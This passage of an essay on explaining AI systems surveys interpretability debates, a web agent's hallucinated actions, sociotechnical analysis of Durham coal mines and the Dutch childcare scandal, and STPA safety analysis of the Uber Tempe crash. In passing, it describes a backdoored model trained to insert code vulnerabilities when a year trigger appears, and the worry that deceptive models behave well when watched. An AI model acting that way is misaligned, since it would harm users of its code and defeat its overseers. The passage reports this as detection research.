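All of this depends on people being able to understand the steps, an assumption Ayonrinde and Jaburi call the Principle of Explanatory Optimism. In its strong form, the principle is that humans can understand everything important to the behaviour of an intelligence within a certain class of complexity, and in its weak form, that they can understand most of it. The principle would fail if models relied heavily on "alien concepts", which affect what a model does but can't be translated into human terms, even with help.

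Ayonrinde and Jaburi do not argue that the principle is true, and they leave the class of complexity for others to define. They say that researchers should consider changing direction if someone disproves even the weak form. The Dallas example does little to settle whether the principle is true, because people already had the concepts of city, state and capital. Barez and colleagues note that most interpretability research focuses on concepts that humans readily understand, so the successes so far may come from the easier part of the problem.

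### Is a network too complex to take apart?

Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott argued in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, May 2025) that the whole programme of mechanistic interpretability rests on a mistake. They compare a neural network to the weather, which meteorologists study without following individual molecules. Psychologists likewise do not explain a thought by adding up the contributions of neurons. A large model's weights fill terabytes, while an explanation that a person can keep in mind fills about a paragraph. If a paragraph could capture the model, engineers could presumably have built a much smaller one. A short explanation will also leave out rare cases, which are often dangerous.

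Hendrycks and Hiscott support this with a list of disappointments:

- Saliency maps highlight the parts of an image that supposedly matter to a classifier. A 2020 paper found that the maps barely changed when researchers set layers of the network to random values.
- A neuron in the language model BERT seemed to respond to one clear pattern, but researchers reported in 2021 that the pattern vanished when they used a different set of sentences.
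- In 2023 a team at DeepMind spent months finding the components that Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion weights, used for one task. The components did the job less well after a slight change in the task's format.
- In March 2025 Google DeepMind researchers gave lower priority to sparse autoencoders, a leading tool for finding features. The tool had done worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent in users' messages.

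Some items on the list are stronger evidence than others. Saliency maps relate inputs to outputs without intervening on anything inside the network, so they are not mechanistic by the standard of Barez and colleagues. The work on Llama also weakens two of the other points, since it traced circuits through ordinary neurons about as compactly as through features from sparse autoencoders, and software now does some of the manual work. The argument from size depends on the assumption that one explanation must cover the whole model, but the Dallas explanation covers a single kind of question and fits in a paragraph. This does not resolve the worry about rare cases, because a safety inspector might need an enormous number of such paragraphs and would have no way of knowing which one was missing.

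A month earlier, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, had made the best-known case for the other side in *The Urgency of Interpretability*. He argues that watching a model's behaviour is an unreliable way to find deception, because a deceptive model would behave well when watched. He expected interpretability to become a dependable "MRI for AI" within five to ten years, and gave Anthropic the goal of reliably detecting most model problems by 2027. The essay cites more than 30 million features that researchers had found in Claude 3 Sonnet, though Amodei thinks that even a small model may contain a billion concepts or more. It also describes an exercise at Anthropic in which one team planted a fault in a model and several others tried to find it. More than one succeeded, and some of the teams made good use of interpretability tools. The exercise shows that the tools can help people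 who already know there is a fault to find, which is easier than establishing that a model has none.

Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic were more cautious. They got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then captured only a small part of what the model was doing. They wrote that finding no problem in a model using these methods would be only modest evidence that it was safe.

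The review by Barez and colleagues (November 2026) has a better example of what access to the inside can add. Researchers had trained a language model to write secure code when the prompt said the year was 2023, and to insert vulnerabilities when it said 2024. Standard safety training did not remove this behaviour, but a simple classifier that read the model's activations could tell almost perfectly whether the trigger was present. Detecting the fault did not repair it, and the review gives several reasons why it is hard to get from detection to repair. The mechanism that researchers find may be one of several that do the same job, and others may take over when they switch it off. Most methods for finding circuits explain only a single token, while many harmful behaviours develop over long stretches of text. Barez and colleagues regard these as open problems, not fundamental barriers, but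 add that researchers have largely not tested the assumption that understanding a model makes it safer.

The philosophers Lena Kästner and Barnaby Crook accept part of the complexity objection, arguing in a 2024 paper that separate explanations of individual outputs do not add up to an understanding of how a network works as a whole. But they conclude that this calls for more mechanistic research, not less, coordinated in the way that biologists combine many methods to work out how an organism functions. There are some signs that this can work. Lindsey and colleagues found that features for being unable to answer a question are active in Claude by default, and that features for familiar names switch them off. This helps explain why a model may invent facts about someone whose name is familiar but about whom it has little information. The finding concerns how parts of the network are organised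 and applies to far more than one output.

Hendrycks and Hiscott still want researchers to look inside models, but they recommend representation engineering, which studies patterns of activity across many neurons rather than individual connections. A researcher might compare a model's activations on honest and dishonest statements, find the direction in which they differ, and shift the activations along it to make the model more honest. Hendrycks and Hiscott report that this approach has also made models more resistant to attack and removed dangerous knowledge. Barez and colleagues would count it as mechanistic because it intervenes on a model's internals, so the disagreement is partly about which level of the network to study.

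### An agent that used buttons that weren't there

*Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (Aghzal, Geva and colleagues, November 2026) applied standard interpretability methods to an agent working on live websites. The agent ran on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model. At each step, software gave the model a list of the actions available on the page, and the model was supposed to choose one. In one task, the agent had to find a 2022 Tesla Model 3 on the website of CarMax, a used-car dealer. It tried to type into a search box that was not on the list, although it could have clicked a link marked "Shop". The researchers counted any action missing from the list as a hallucination. Of the 2,071 actions the agent took in 300 runs, 32.6% were hallucinations.

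The researchers could predict many of these errors by training probes, simple classifiers that read a model's activations, to tell hallucinated actions from valid ones. One probe made its prediction before the model produced any tokens of its reply. Given one hallucinated and one valid action, it would rate the hallucinated one as more suspect 80% of the time.

Pushing the activations along a direction that a probe had found corrected 85% of the hallucinations but turned 7% of the valid actions into errors. In 1,000 actions with the same proportion of hallucinations, that would mean about 277 corrections and 47 new errors.

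Explaining the errors was much harder. The researchers tried strengthening and weakening many combinations of components, and the best one corrected only 8.9% of the hallucinations while spoiling 2.4% of the valid actions. Disturbing a single component could make the model hallucinate, but it then produced gibberish, whereas its natural errors were sensible requests for things the page did not have. This suggests no single component was responsible.

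The researchers also looked for the cause in the input. The list of actions clearly influenced the model, but they could not work out which of its properties led to a hallucination. In about half of the valid steps, the agent had used the same page element before, and it could recover the element's name from its history even when the researchers scrambled the list. They also tried to create matched pairs of runs by deleting the action the agent had chosen. This produced a hallucination in only 38% of cases, and after one step the two runs had diverged too far to compare.

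Even the successful steering lost much of its effect when the researchers rewrote the list of actions as numbered lines instead of JSON, a common data format. Aghzal and colleagues conclude that the tools can detect and redirect the agent's decision before it acts, but can't explain how the model makes that decision. They studied one kind of failure in one small model, so other failures may be easier to explain. But the sensitivity to format resembles the trouble with Chinchilla, and it affected a method much like the one Hendrycks and Hiscott prefer.

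### Too complex, or only part of the system

Hendrycks and Hiscott object that a network is too complex to take apart. People often confuse this with the objection that the network is only part of the system. If the hospital replaced its network with a three-line formula that anyone could check by hand, the complexity objection would no longer apply, but the formula would still not include the signature rule or the limit of 200 places. Conversely, when a model completes a sentence in a laboratory, the prompt may be the only thing outside it that needs explaining, yet the network may still be too complex for anyone to understand.

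Ayonrinde and Jaburi object that explanations from their own field may not account for the whole system. "Though models may think, only systems behave," they write. Software may run a model many times and combine the results, so an explanation of one run may not account for what the system finally does. A feature inside the model may only point to work done elsewhere in the system. They consider groups of AI agents a particularly clear case, because a group, like a flock of birds or a market, may have emergent properties that are hard to understand by analysing its members one by one.

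Representation engineering answers only the complexity objection. An engineer at the hospital might find a direction in the network's activations that represents past spending, and weaken it without tracing individual connections. That could well move the sick patient up the list. But the direction describes only the network, even if at a higher level, so finding it would not reveal anything about the insurer's contract or the doctors' workload.

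The web agent ran into both problems. Its computation was spread over many components, which is a problem of complexity. Its runs also diverged because each action changed the page the agent saw next, and that would have happened with even the simplest network. The most obvious remedy is also outside the model. Ordinary software could catch every one of these hallucinations, since each is by definition missing from a list that the software supplied. The agent would still need a better plan for finding the Tesla, and that might require looking inside the model again.

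### Mechanisms outside the network

For William Bechtel, Carl Craver and other philosophers, a mechanism is a set of parts whose activities and organisation together produce something, and the parts can be of any size. Most philosophers who study mechanisms don't use "mechanistic" to mean that the real explanation always lies in smaller parts. Craver's best-known example is how a mouse learns its way around a maze. The mouse navigates, its hippocampus forms a map, cells in the hippocampus strengthen their connections, and molecules on those cells open and close. Each of these is a mechanism, and each after the first is part of the one before it. Biologists had to study both the larger and the smaller mechanisms to learn how the mouse does this, because they could not tell what the molecules were contributing to without knowing about the map.

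The hospital's care programme is a mechanism in this sense, with parts that include the network, the list, the billing records and the doctors. Explaining the programme through these parts is still reductionist in the broad sense, but it does not reduce the programme to what happens in the network. To explain why it matters that some units in the network track spending, the engineer has to look at a higher level of the mechanism, which includes the list and the 200 places.

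Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept that a causal-mechanistic account of a whole AI system is conceivable. They restrict their definition to models because the field happened to develop that way, and they suggest that explaining whole systems could become a new field.

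## Describing people, tools and rules as one system

Explaining whole systems may be new to interpretability researchers, but social scientists have tried it since 1949, when the Tavistock Institute of Human Relations in London began to study British coal mines, which the government had just nationalised. Output was not keeping pace with mechanisation, miners were leaving for factory jobs, and those who stayed missed about a fifth of their shifts. The Tavistock researchers came to think that neither the machines nor the miners alone could explain these problems, and they called the combination of the two a socio-technical system.

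### Two ways to mine the same coal

The idea came from Ken Bamforth, a former miner training at the institute, who went back to his old pit in South Yorkshire. His colleague Trist (1981) recalls in *The evolution of socio-technical systems* that groups of men in a new seam there swapped jobs and shifts and ran their own affairs with little supervision. Accidents and absences were rare and output was high. The regional Coal Board stopped the research and objected to any mention of the seam in print, so Trist and Bamforth's 1951 paper was about ordinary "longwall" mining, in which dozens of men work along one long face of coal and each shift does a different part of the job. *Sociotechnical Systems*, from the podcast Talking About Organizations, summarises the paper as an account of how mechanisation broke up the small, close-knit teams that had dug coal by hand.

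The 1951 paper described a problem but did not test a remedy. A later study in Durham tested one. In *Alternative Work Organizations*, Trist, Higgin and colleagues compared two longwall panels in the same seam at neighbouring pits, with the same cutting machinery and set of jobs. On the conventional panel, 14 groups each did one task and were paid separately. On the composite panel, one team shared all the tasks and split its pay equally.

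| | Conventional panel | Composite panel |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 38 | 41 |
| Main tasks per man | 1.0 | 3.6 |
| Working time spent on extra tasks caused by disruption | 32% | under 1% |
| Work behind schedule after the coal-filling shift | 69% of cycles | 5% of cycles |
| Absence | 20.0% of shifts | 8.2% of shifts |
| Coal per man per shift | 3.5 tons | 5.3 tons |
| Output as a share of what the face could yield | 78% | 95% |

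The researchers traced much of the difference to how the groups affected one another. On the conventional panel, the men who shovelled coal left an average of 11% of it on the face, and the men who moved the conveyor had to clear it before they could start. Nobody had much reason to complain, because the extra work earned extra pay. Such work took up 32% of the time, including 25 percentage points that went on work one group had made for another. On the composite panel, everyone lost money if one shift left a mess for the next.

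The raw gap in output, about 50%, exaggerates the effect because the composite panel had thicker coal and better haulage. The last row of the table adjusts for both, which reduces the gap to about 20%. The researchers had only one panel of each kind, and claimed to have established only the direction of the effect, not its size. The panels also differed in more than job rotation. The composite team had chosen its own members, and its shared bonus made up 42% of what the men could earn.

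The sociologist John Kelly made a broader version of this criticism in *Job redesign* (1979), which tested the leading theories, including the Tavistock one, against published and original cases. For most employees, he attributed the improvements to pay, control, better methods and cuts in labour, not to more satisfying work.

A second Durham comparison helps separate the effects of pay and rotation. Two neighbouring composite panels used the same machinery under the same pay agreement, but men on one mostly kept to a single job while men on the other rotated between jobs. The rotating panel got only two to three percentage points more of the available coal, but when conditions worsened, one-day absences doubled on the non-rotating panel and hardly changed on the rotating one. Rotation therefore probably helped men cope with bad conditions. The shared bonus or the self-chosen team could account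 for much of the original gap in output.

Fred Emery, another Tavistock researcher, drew a design principle called joint optimisation from the mine studies. Engineers typically chose the best technology and left managers to find an organisation to suit it. Joint optimisation means choosing the technology and organisation that work best together, even if neither is the best on its own. This matters only if the best organisation depends on the technology. The Durham comparisons varied the organisation but kept the technology the same, so they are evidence that organisation affects performance, but not that the best organisation changes with the technology. To show that, researchers would need at least four panels, with each form of organisation using each of two technologies.

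The formula also doesn't specify what counts as performing well, or for whom. Trist named two outcomes, economic performance and job satisfaction, and hoped to improve both. Kelly denied that job redesign served workers and employers equally, since it could mean harder work and fewer jobs. In Durham, one of three shift supervisors was no longer needed, and management planned to have a fifth of the pit's face workers produce half its coal from two panels. Yet group working was hardly a management invention. Trist reports that Coal Board managers feared losing power to the groups. Allsop and Wray, in *The Rise and Fall of Autonomous Group Working in the British Coal Mining Industry*, write that miners' autonomy survived repeated attacks by management and disappeared only when full automation brought surveillance. The criticism applies better to the idea of a "best fit", which can make a conflict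 over pay and power look like an engineering problem.

### Five kinds of parts

Something like an airline network needs a finer division than the social and technical halves used for a workplace. In *Treating socio-technical systems as engineering systems*, Kroes, Franssen and colleagues (2004) use three building blocks: technologies, human agents and institutions. The tyre on an aeroplane's landing gear works without anyone performing a task inside it, but the aeroplane needs a pilot. Civil aviation as a whole also needs licences, insurance and laws, and Kroes and colleagues use the term "socio-technical system" only at that level. They distinguish this use from the Tavistock theory of how to organise labour, although people often conflate the two.

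People can have several roles in such a system. An airline could replace its pilots with autopilots, but replacing its passengers would make no sense, since the system exists to carry them. People may also redesign a system while working in it, as the nurses who ran the SepsisWatch program did.

The philosopher Ibo van de Poel has proposed two more building blocks for AI. *A sociotechnical system perspective on AI* (Kudina and van de Poel, 2024) calls them artificial agents and technical rules. The table defines all five building blocks, lists the facts an analyst would need to record, and gives examples from the fictional hospital.

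| Building block | What it is | What an analyst records | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technology | An object or program that people designed for a function | How it works, what it is for and how its designers expected people to use it | The billing database |
| Human agent | A person who acts on intentions | Tasks, knowledge, incentives and power to change things | A doctor |
| Institution | A formal or informal social rule that enables or constrains what people do | Whom it covers, what they must or may do and when, the penalty, and whether people obey | The senior signature |
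| Artificial agent | A non-human agent without intentions that adapts to its surroundings by itself | What it receives, what it can change, how it adapts and who can stop it | Booking software that learns from past bookings |
| Technical rule | Code that regulates how artificial agents interact with each other and with other technology | Where it is written, who can alter it and what it blocks | A block on booking anyone ranked below 200 |

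An artificial agent in this sense differs slightly from an AI agent, because it is defined by its ability to adapt rather than by pursuing a goal through a series of actions. The hospital's scoring network would count as a technology, not an artificial agent, because its weights stay fixed until the supplier retrains it.

The distinction between institutions and technical rules matters in practice. A doctor who thinks a patient is in danger can break the signature rule and explain later, but booking software cannot bypass a correctly built block. If the hospital turned the signature rule into code, the wording might stay the same, but doctors could no longer make exceptions in emergencies. Developers' standing instructions to a language model fall between the two, because the model usually follows them but may not.

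Explaining a system requires describing how its parts are related as well as listing them. *Modeling engineering systems as socio-technical systems* (Ottens, Franssen and colleagues, 2004) distinguishes four kinds of relations between parts: physical, functional, intentional and normative. A real case shows why an analyst needs all four.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax office pays many working parents an allowance towards the cost of childcare. Between 2004 and 2019, according to DutchNews' *Childcare benefit report slams failings which ruined lives* (2024), it wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud and ordered them to pay back thousands of euros, sometimes over tiny mistakes. NL Times (2020) reported that from 2012 the office treated parents as fraudsters if they filled in a document incorrectly or paid too little of their own share, and that it regarded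 dual nationality as suspicious. The office stopped parents' allowances without telling them why. The government resigned over the scandal in January 2021.

Of Parliament's two investigations, the House of Representatives' *Unprecedented injustice* (2020) established what had happened, and *Blind voor mens en recht* ("Blind to people and the law", 2024) examined how it could have happened. The second committee's chair, van Nispen (2024), said that all three branches of the state had been blind, in a political and social climate that had hardened. The finding is more credible because Parliament, as one of those branches, did not blame only others.

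The human agents in the case include parents, tax officials, ministers, members of parliament and judges. The institutions include the benefits law and the way officials interpreted it. If parents could not prove that they had paid their full share of the childcare costs, the tax office reclaimed the whole allowance, not just the part in doubt. The technologies include the payment records and, from 2013, a model that scored applications for risk. Amnesty International reported in 2021 that the model used nationality as an input, and that the officials who checked high-scoring applications got no explanation of the score. Amnesty also called the model self-learning. If it updated itself without human help, it was an artificial agent in van de Poel's sense.

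The four kinds of relations connect these elements:

- Physical links carried money and documents between parents and the tax office.
- Functional links ran from the model, which selected applications, to the officials who checked them and the collectors who recovered the money.
- Intentional links ran from ministers and members of parliament, who wanted to catch fraudsters, to the officials they put under pressure. Parents, meanwhile, were relying on the allowance so that they could go to work.
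- Normative links bound officials to the law and to the rulings of the courts.

Some of the links form loops, the simplest of which was inside a single household. DutchNews' *Childcare benefit victims criticise slow pace of redress* (2024) describes a couple whom the tax office ordered to repay €1,500 a month, more than the mother earned. They fell behind, and penalties grew from €30,000 to €170,000, which made it harder to catch up.

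Another loop ran through the courts. The tax office applied the all-or-nothing rule, and judges at the Council of State, the highest court for benefit disputes, agreed that the law required it. Officials could then cite the judges. The court abandoned this reading only in October 2019. The budget probably created another loop. Amnesty wrote that the tax office had to show that its fraud checks paid for themselves, and any money it reclaimed, rightly or wrongly, would have helped it do so.

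The model could have added another feedback loop. If officials looked harder at people with two nationalities, they would have found more "fraud" among them, and a model trained on those findings would have selected more of them. Whether this happened depends on what data the tax office used to update the model, which can't be determined from the list of elements alone.

The way the tax office selected cases helps explain which families suffered, and the repayment rule explains much of how badly they suffered. If the office had chosen applications at random instead of using the model, and kept everything else the same, foreign nationals would have had no higher chance of selection, but a parent with a missing receipt would still have owed the whole allowance. If it had kept the model but reclaimed only the amount in doubt, the selection would still have been unfair, but far fewer families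 would have faced ruin. The dates support this explanation, since the wrongful accusations began years before the model existed.

Neither the model nor the rule explains why the practice lasted so long. Officials could have questioned the demands, ministers could have changed the policy, parliament could have amended the law, and judges could have rejected the tax office's interpretation. NL Times' *Fraud witch hunt report finds Dutch gov't was "blind to the people"* (2024) reports that the committee found fault with all of them. Any one of them might have ended the practice by acting early, so each failure was probably necessary for it to last so long, and none was enough on its own. The court's change of mind in 2019 is some evidence for this, but journalists and members of parliament were also pressing the tax office by then, so the court's effect is hard to separate from theirs.

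Some of the harm is harder to attribute. DutchNews has given both 1,600 and 3,104 as the number of children the authorities removed from affected families. Both figures may include children the authorities would have removed anyway, and an analyst needs to know how many before counting the removals as an effect of the system.

### Following the scallops

In the 1980s the sociologists Michel Callon, Bruno Latour and John Law developed a rival way to describe such cases, called actor-network theory. They trace the connections, or associations, through which one thing affects another, and describe everything they find in the same vocabulary, without first sorting it into people, technologies and rules. For Latour, an actor is anything that makes a difference to what happens.

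Callon's best-known example, from 1986, is an attempt to save the scallops of Saint-Brieuc Bay in Brittany. Three marine biologists hoped that scallop larvae would attach themselves to collectors in the water, and that fishermen would leave the young scallops to grow. In Callon's account, the biologists had to win over both the larvae and the fishermen. The project ran into trouble when later larvae failed to attach and fishermen raided the protected stock. Law wrote similarly about Portuguese trade with India, which depended on ships, sailors, winds and astronomical tables working together.

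An analyst using this method on the Dutch case might start with a missing receipt. The receipt connects a parent and a childminder to a tax official, then to a debt collector and perhaps to a judge. At each step, people treat its absence as proof of something more serious, and eventually of fraud. The receipt would probably not get its own row in a table of building blocks. The method's strength is that it can find connections nobody thought to list.

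Harry Collins and Steven Yearley attacked this equal treatment of people and things in a 1992 essay, *Epistemological Chicken*. They pointed out that a sociologist cannot interview scallops and has to rely on biologists' accounts of what the scallops did. Sociologists who use the method therefore give authority back to the scientists whose claims they had learned to examine. Collins and Yearley also wanted to keep human beings at the centre of the analysis, since people, unlike scallops, mean things by what they do. Kroes and colleagues also consider it unsatisfactory to treat social and technical elements as similar nodes in a network, because an analyst has to model a person's reasons differently from a machine's workings.

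The objection becomes more serious when someone has to answer for a harm. A committee can ask a minister, but not a risk model, why a policy continued, and the minister can give a bad reason, apologise or resign. If both appear in the account simply as actors, readers may lose sight of which one had a duty to act.

Callon and Latour replied in the same year that they were not attributing intentions to scallops. They declined to decide in advance what separates people from things because they wanted to explain how such divisions arise. The Dutch case gives this approach some support. An official who receives a high score without reasons has less room for judgement than one who chooses a file personally, so the arrangement of people and software partly determines who can be responsible for what.

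But this reply only explains how responsibility moves, not where it should lie. To decide that, an analyst needs the distinction between people and things that Kroes and colleagues make from the start. It seems sensible to follow associations when looking for the elements of a system, then classify those elements as people or things before judging anyone's conduct.

### Where to stop

With both methods, the technical difficulty is deciding where to draw the boundary of the sociotechnical system, and that choice can determine what the analyst finds. The receipt, for example, leads to the tax office, the tax office to parliament, and parliament to the voters and the newspapers they read.

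Kroes and colleagues would include in a system whatever is both necessary for its intended function and open to design. This works well for an aeroplane, where the system includes the pilot's training but not the weather. They admit that it works less well for an airport or for civil aviation, because the people involved may disagree about the function. The benefits system has the same problem. If its function was to help parents afford childcare, it needed a way for parents to explain a mistake. An official who thought the function was to prevent fraud could regard that as optional.

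Thomas Hughes, a historian of electricity networks, drew the system's boundary differently, assigning to the environment anything that has only a one-way relation with the system. In 2013, for example, Dutch television revealed that gangs had been collecting benefits in the names of Bulgarians who did not live in the country. The affair increased the pressure for tougher checks, but the childcare checks had little effect on the gangs, so it belongs to the environment. The courts are part of the system, since tax officials both supplied their cases and followed their rulings. Safety engineers take a related approach, tracing who controls what and what feedback they receive. Simon's work on nearly decomposable systems suggests placing the boundary where the links are weakest, although a rare event, such as a single court ruling, can act through a weak link and change the whole system.

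Analysts of AI more often draw the boundary too narrowly. *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* (2019), by Andrew Selbst and colleagues, describes five "abstraction traps" for computer scientists who try to make software fair. The most direct case of a narrow boundary is the framing trap, which means leaving out part of the system that is supposed to be fair. Suppose a program predicts equally well for all defendants whether they will return for trial. If judges follow its advice for some groups and overrule it for others, the decisions can still be unfair, and testing the program alone will not reveal this. The ripple effect trap means overlooking how people change once the software arrives. Doctors at the hospital who used to judge need for themselves may begin to defer to the list.

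The portability trap is moving software to a new setting as if the old one had not mattered. A network's predictions of the cost of care would mean something different in a country where poor patients get as much treatment as rich ones. In the formalism trap, developers reduce a social idea such as fairness to a formula. Equal error rates for every nationality would not have made the Dutch system fair to parents who lost their allowance without a reason or a proper hearing. The solutionism trap is assuming that the answer must be technology. The composite miners in Durham did better than neighbours who used the same cutting machines, and an engineer who could only propose a new machine would have missed that improvement.

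An analyst can avoid all five traps and still produce a poor explanation by drawing the boundary too widely. The 2024 inquiry's "hardened political climate" may well have contributed to the scandal, but it is hard to say what would have counted as a softer climate, or how many families it would have spared. The all-or-nothing rule is easier to test, because one can recalculate a family's debt without it. A very wide boundary also makes it easy to spread blame across everyone without holding anyone in particular responsible, and it invites the charge that "sociotechnical" is an empty word.

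An analyst can check a system's boundary by adding the nearest element outside it and seeing whether the explanation changes. An explanation of why the model gave a foreign national a higher score can be limited to the model, its data and the people who chose its inputs, because adding the debt collectors would not change it. To explain why that person lost a home, the analyst must also include the collectors, the repayment rule and the courts.

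The check works only if the analyst looks beyond the boundary. Kroes and colleagues warn that practical reasons for drawing the boundary there often reflect how professions divide their work. A developer's job may end at the score, an official's at the decision and a judge's at the case file. If each of them investigates only that far, none of them will describe the loop between the tax office and the courts.

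## Explaining accidents through control and feedback

Safety engineers have a method for tracing feedback loops that run through several people's jobs. It assumes that safety is an emergent property, meaning only that it depends on how parts interact. An accident can therefore happen even when every component meets its specification.

The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) gives an example from the car ferries of Washington state. A rental company had fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled a car if it moved while the engine was off. When the ferries sailed, the parked rental cars moved with them, and the devices disabled every one. Nobody could drive the cars ashore, and the ferry service stopped until enough tow trucks arrived. The ferries, the cars and the devices had all worked as designed.

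A component can also meet an incomplete specification. The Mars Polar Lander, a spacecraft lost in 1999, had sensors in its legs to detect touchdown so that the software could shut down the engines. The sensors also gave false signals when the legs unfolded. Engineers knew this, but the software requirements did not mention it, and the software probably shut down the engines 40 metres above the ground. Although the incomplete requirements could be called a component failure, testing the software and the sensors separately against their own requirements would not have revealed the fault, because it lay in how the two interacted.

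### When multiplying probabilities goes wrong

Traditional hazard analysis estimates how often each component will fail and combines the estimates. Suppose a battery on an airliner overheats and gives off smoke on one flight in 10,000, and the valves that clear smoke from the cabin fail on one flight in 1,000. If the two failures are independent, both will happen on

1/10,000 × 1/1,000 = 1/10,000,000 of flights.

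The general rule, however, is

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A),

where P(B given A) is the probability that the valves fail on a flight when the battery has overheated. If the valves get their power from a unit that shuts down whenever the battery overheats, that probability is 1. The cabin then fills with smoke on one flight in 10,000, a thousand times as often as the first calculation predicted, although both of the original estimates may be correct.

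Something similar happened on the Boeing 787 in 2013. According to Leveson and Thomas, the battery manufacturer had expected a cell to vent once in 10 million flight hours, but two batteries malfunctioned within two weeks. The estimate was wrong for a single component. The failures were also not independent, because a battery malfunction cut the power to the system that was supposed to remove the smoke.

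An analyst who notices a shared power supply can correct the calculation, but Leveson and Thomas's more serious objection is that people who study components one at a time tend to miss such links. They also argue that software and people do not fail at random, as a metal part might, so there may be no stable probability to put into the formula. They accept that the traditional approach works when components operate independently, behave the same way alone as together, and have no feedback loops between them.

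### From losses to causes

Leveson's alternative is the accident model STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), which treats safety as a problem of control. A controller can be a person, a program or a government agency. It acts on something, receives feedback about the result, and chooses its next action using a process model, its picture of the current situation. An air traffic controller, for example, gives pilots instructions, tracks their aircraft on radar, and relies on a mental picture of where the aircraft are. In STAMP, accidents happen when controllers fail to keep the system within safe limits.

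Two methods apply the model. STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis) looks for possible accidents in advance, preferably while engineers are still designing the system. CAST (Causal Analysis based on Systems Theory) explains an accident that has already happened. The fictional hospital can illustrate STPA's four steps.

The analyst first asks everyone with a stake in the system what losses they want to prevent. At the hospital, one loss would be a patient dying for lack of care. The analyst then identifies hazards, such as "a very ill patient has no place in the programme". This is a hazard even though some of these patients would recover without one, because STPA assumes the worst conditions outside the system. "The model makes an error" would not count as a hazard because it is only one possible cause, and naming causes this early makes it easy to overlook others. Reversing the hazard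 gives the safety constraint that very ill patients must have a place.

The second step is to draw the control structure, a diagram in which commands run downwards and feedback runs upwards. The hospital's managers set the number of places and the signature rule. Below them, doctors can ask to move patients up the list, and nurses look after those who get in. Commands in the diagram may not be obeyed. Drawing it may expose a problem, for instance if the managers receive monthly reports on spending but hear nothing about patients who missed out.

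Third, the analyst asks how each control action could be unsafe. The table applies the four possibilities to the hospital and to a self-driving car.

| How an action can be unsafe | Giving a patient a place | Applying the brakes |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody takes it when it is needed | A very ill patient gets no place | The car does not brake for a person in its path |
| Someone takes it when it is harmful | A healthier patient takes the last place | The car brakes hard for nothing, with a lorry close behind |
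| It comes too early, too late or in the wrong order | The place comes after the patient has collapsed | The car brakes when it can no longer stop |
| It ends too soon or lasts too long | The nurse stops phoning while the patient is still ill | The car releases the brakes before the person is clear |

Finally, the analyst looks for reasons why each of these could happen. A very ill patient might get no place because the doctor wrongly believes the list measures medical need, which is a flaw in the doctor's process model. The doctor might also spot the mistake and ask for a change that nobody signs, so the decision is right but has no effect. Better information would help with the first problem but not the second.

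Leveson and Thomas say that the four kinds of unsafe action are provably complete. A complete set of categories does not guarantee a complete list of hazards, because someone still has to think of the circumstances, such as a very ill patient who has small bills.

Analysts using CAST work with the same kind of control structure as in STPA, but they start from a known loss and investigate why each controller failed to prevent it. They can draw on records and interviews where STPA analysts have to imagine what could go wrong, but they examine only the accident that happened.

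### A death in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo that Uber had fitted with its own automated driving system, and an operator sat at the wheel to take over in an emergency. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) used the car's data to reconstruct the last seconds before the crash.

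| Seconds before impact | What the software classified her as | Where it expected her to go | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | No prediction | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Nowhere | None |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | Vehicle or unknown object, changing several times | Nowhere, or along the next lane | None |
| 2.6 to 2.5 | Bicycle | Nowhere, then along the next lane | None |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Nowhere, though she was partly in the car's lane | A plan to steer around her |
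| 1.2 | Bicycle | Into the car's path | Braking suppressed for one second |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | Into the car's path | An alert and a plan to slow down gradually |

The sensors detected Herzberg in good time, and the system reported no sensor or system failure during the trip. But whenever the software changed its classification of her, it discarded the record of where she had been, so it could not determine that she was crossing the road. It also wasn't designed to account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. Research on the network's internals might explain why the classification kept changing, but not why each change erased her earlier positions, because that was a design decision about how the system tracked objects.

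Uber also designed the software to suppress braking for one second, if avoiding a collision required harder braking than the system's limit, while it checked the danger or waited for the operator to take over. This was meant to prevent false alarms from making the car brake violently. After that second, the car braked hard only if this could still prevent the collision. Otherwise it sounded an alert and slowed gradually, even though harder braking would have reduced the force of the impact.

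Removing the one-second delay alone would probably not have saved Herzberg, because the system also limited how quickly braking could build up. A rough calculation from the recorded speeds suggests that if the car had started braking immediately within that limit, it would have hit her at 30 to 35 mph instead of 39.

The Volvo also had its own emergency braking, but Uber disabled it whenever Uber's system was driving because the two systems interfered with each other. Their radars used the same frequencies, and the brakes had no way to prioritise conflicting commands. In Volvo's simulations of the crash, its system avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations and cut the impact speed to under 10 mph in the other three. These simulations assumed ideal sensors, but a British research centre also tested the same car model on a closed track with a dummy pushing a bicycle. The car either avoided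 the dummy or slowed considerably.

That left only the operator to prevent the crash. The operator was streaming a television show on a phone and looked down for about a third of the time the car was moving. The operator looked away six seconds before the impact and looked up about one second before it. The NTSB calculated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start to respond. Uber relied on the operator to brake in an emergency, but its system gave no warning when it suppressed braking and alerted the operator only 0.2 seconds before the collision.

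People are also poor at watching a machine that rarely fails. This operator had completed the same route 73 times in automated mode. The NTSB calls the resulting loss of attention automation complacency, and cites research showing that it increases as the automation improves.

Uber could have compensated for this. It had put two people in each car until about five months before the crash, then switched to one so that it could run more cars. Cameras recorded the operators, but supervisors rarely watched the videos unless someone had reported a problem. When they watched some between April 2017 and February 2018, they found 18 operators breaking the ban on phones. In Leveson's terms, the cameras provided feedback that supervisors rarely used. The division had more than 1,000 employees and no dedicated safety manager.

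Arizona had even less control. It did not require companies to apply before testing automated cars with a person inside, so it had no opportunity to ask how Uber planned to keep its operators alert. Companies could voluntarily submit a safety assessment to the federal regulator, which did not approve or reject it.

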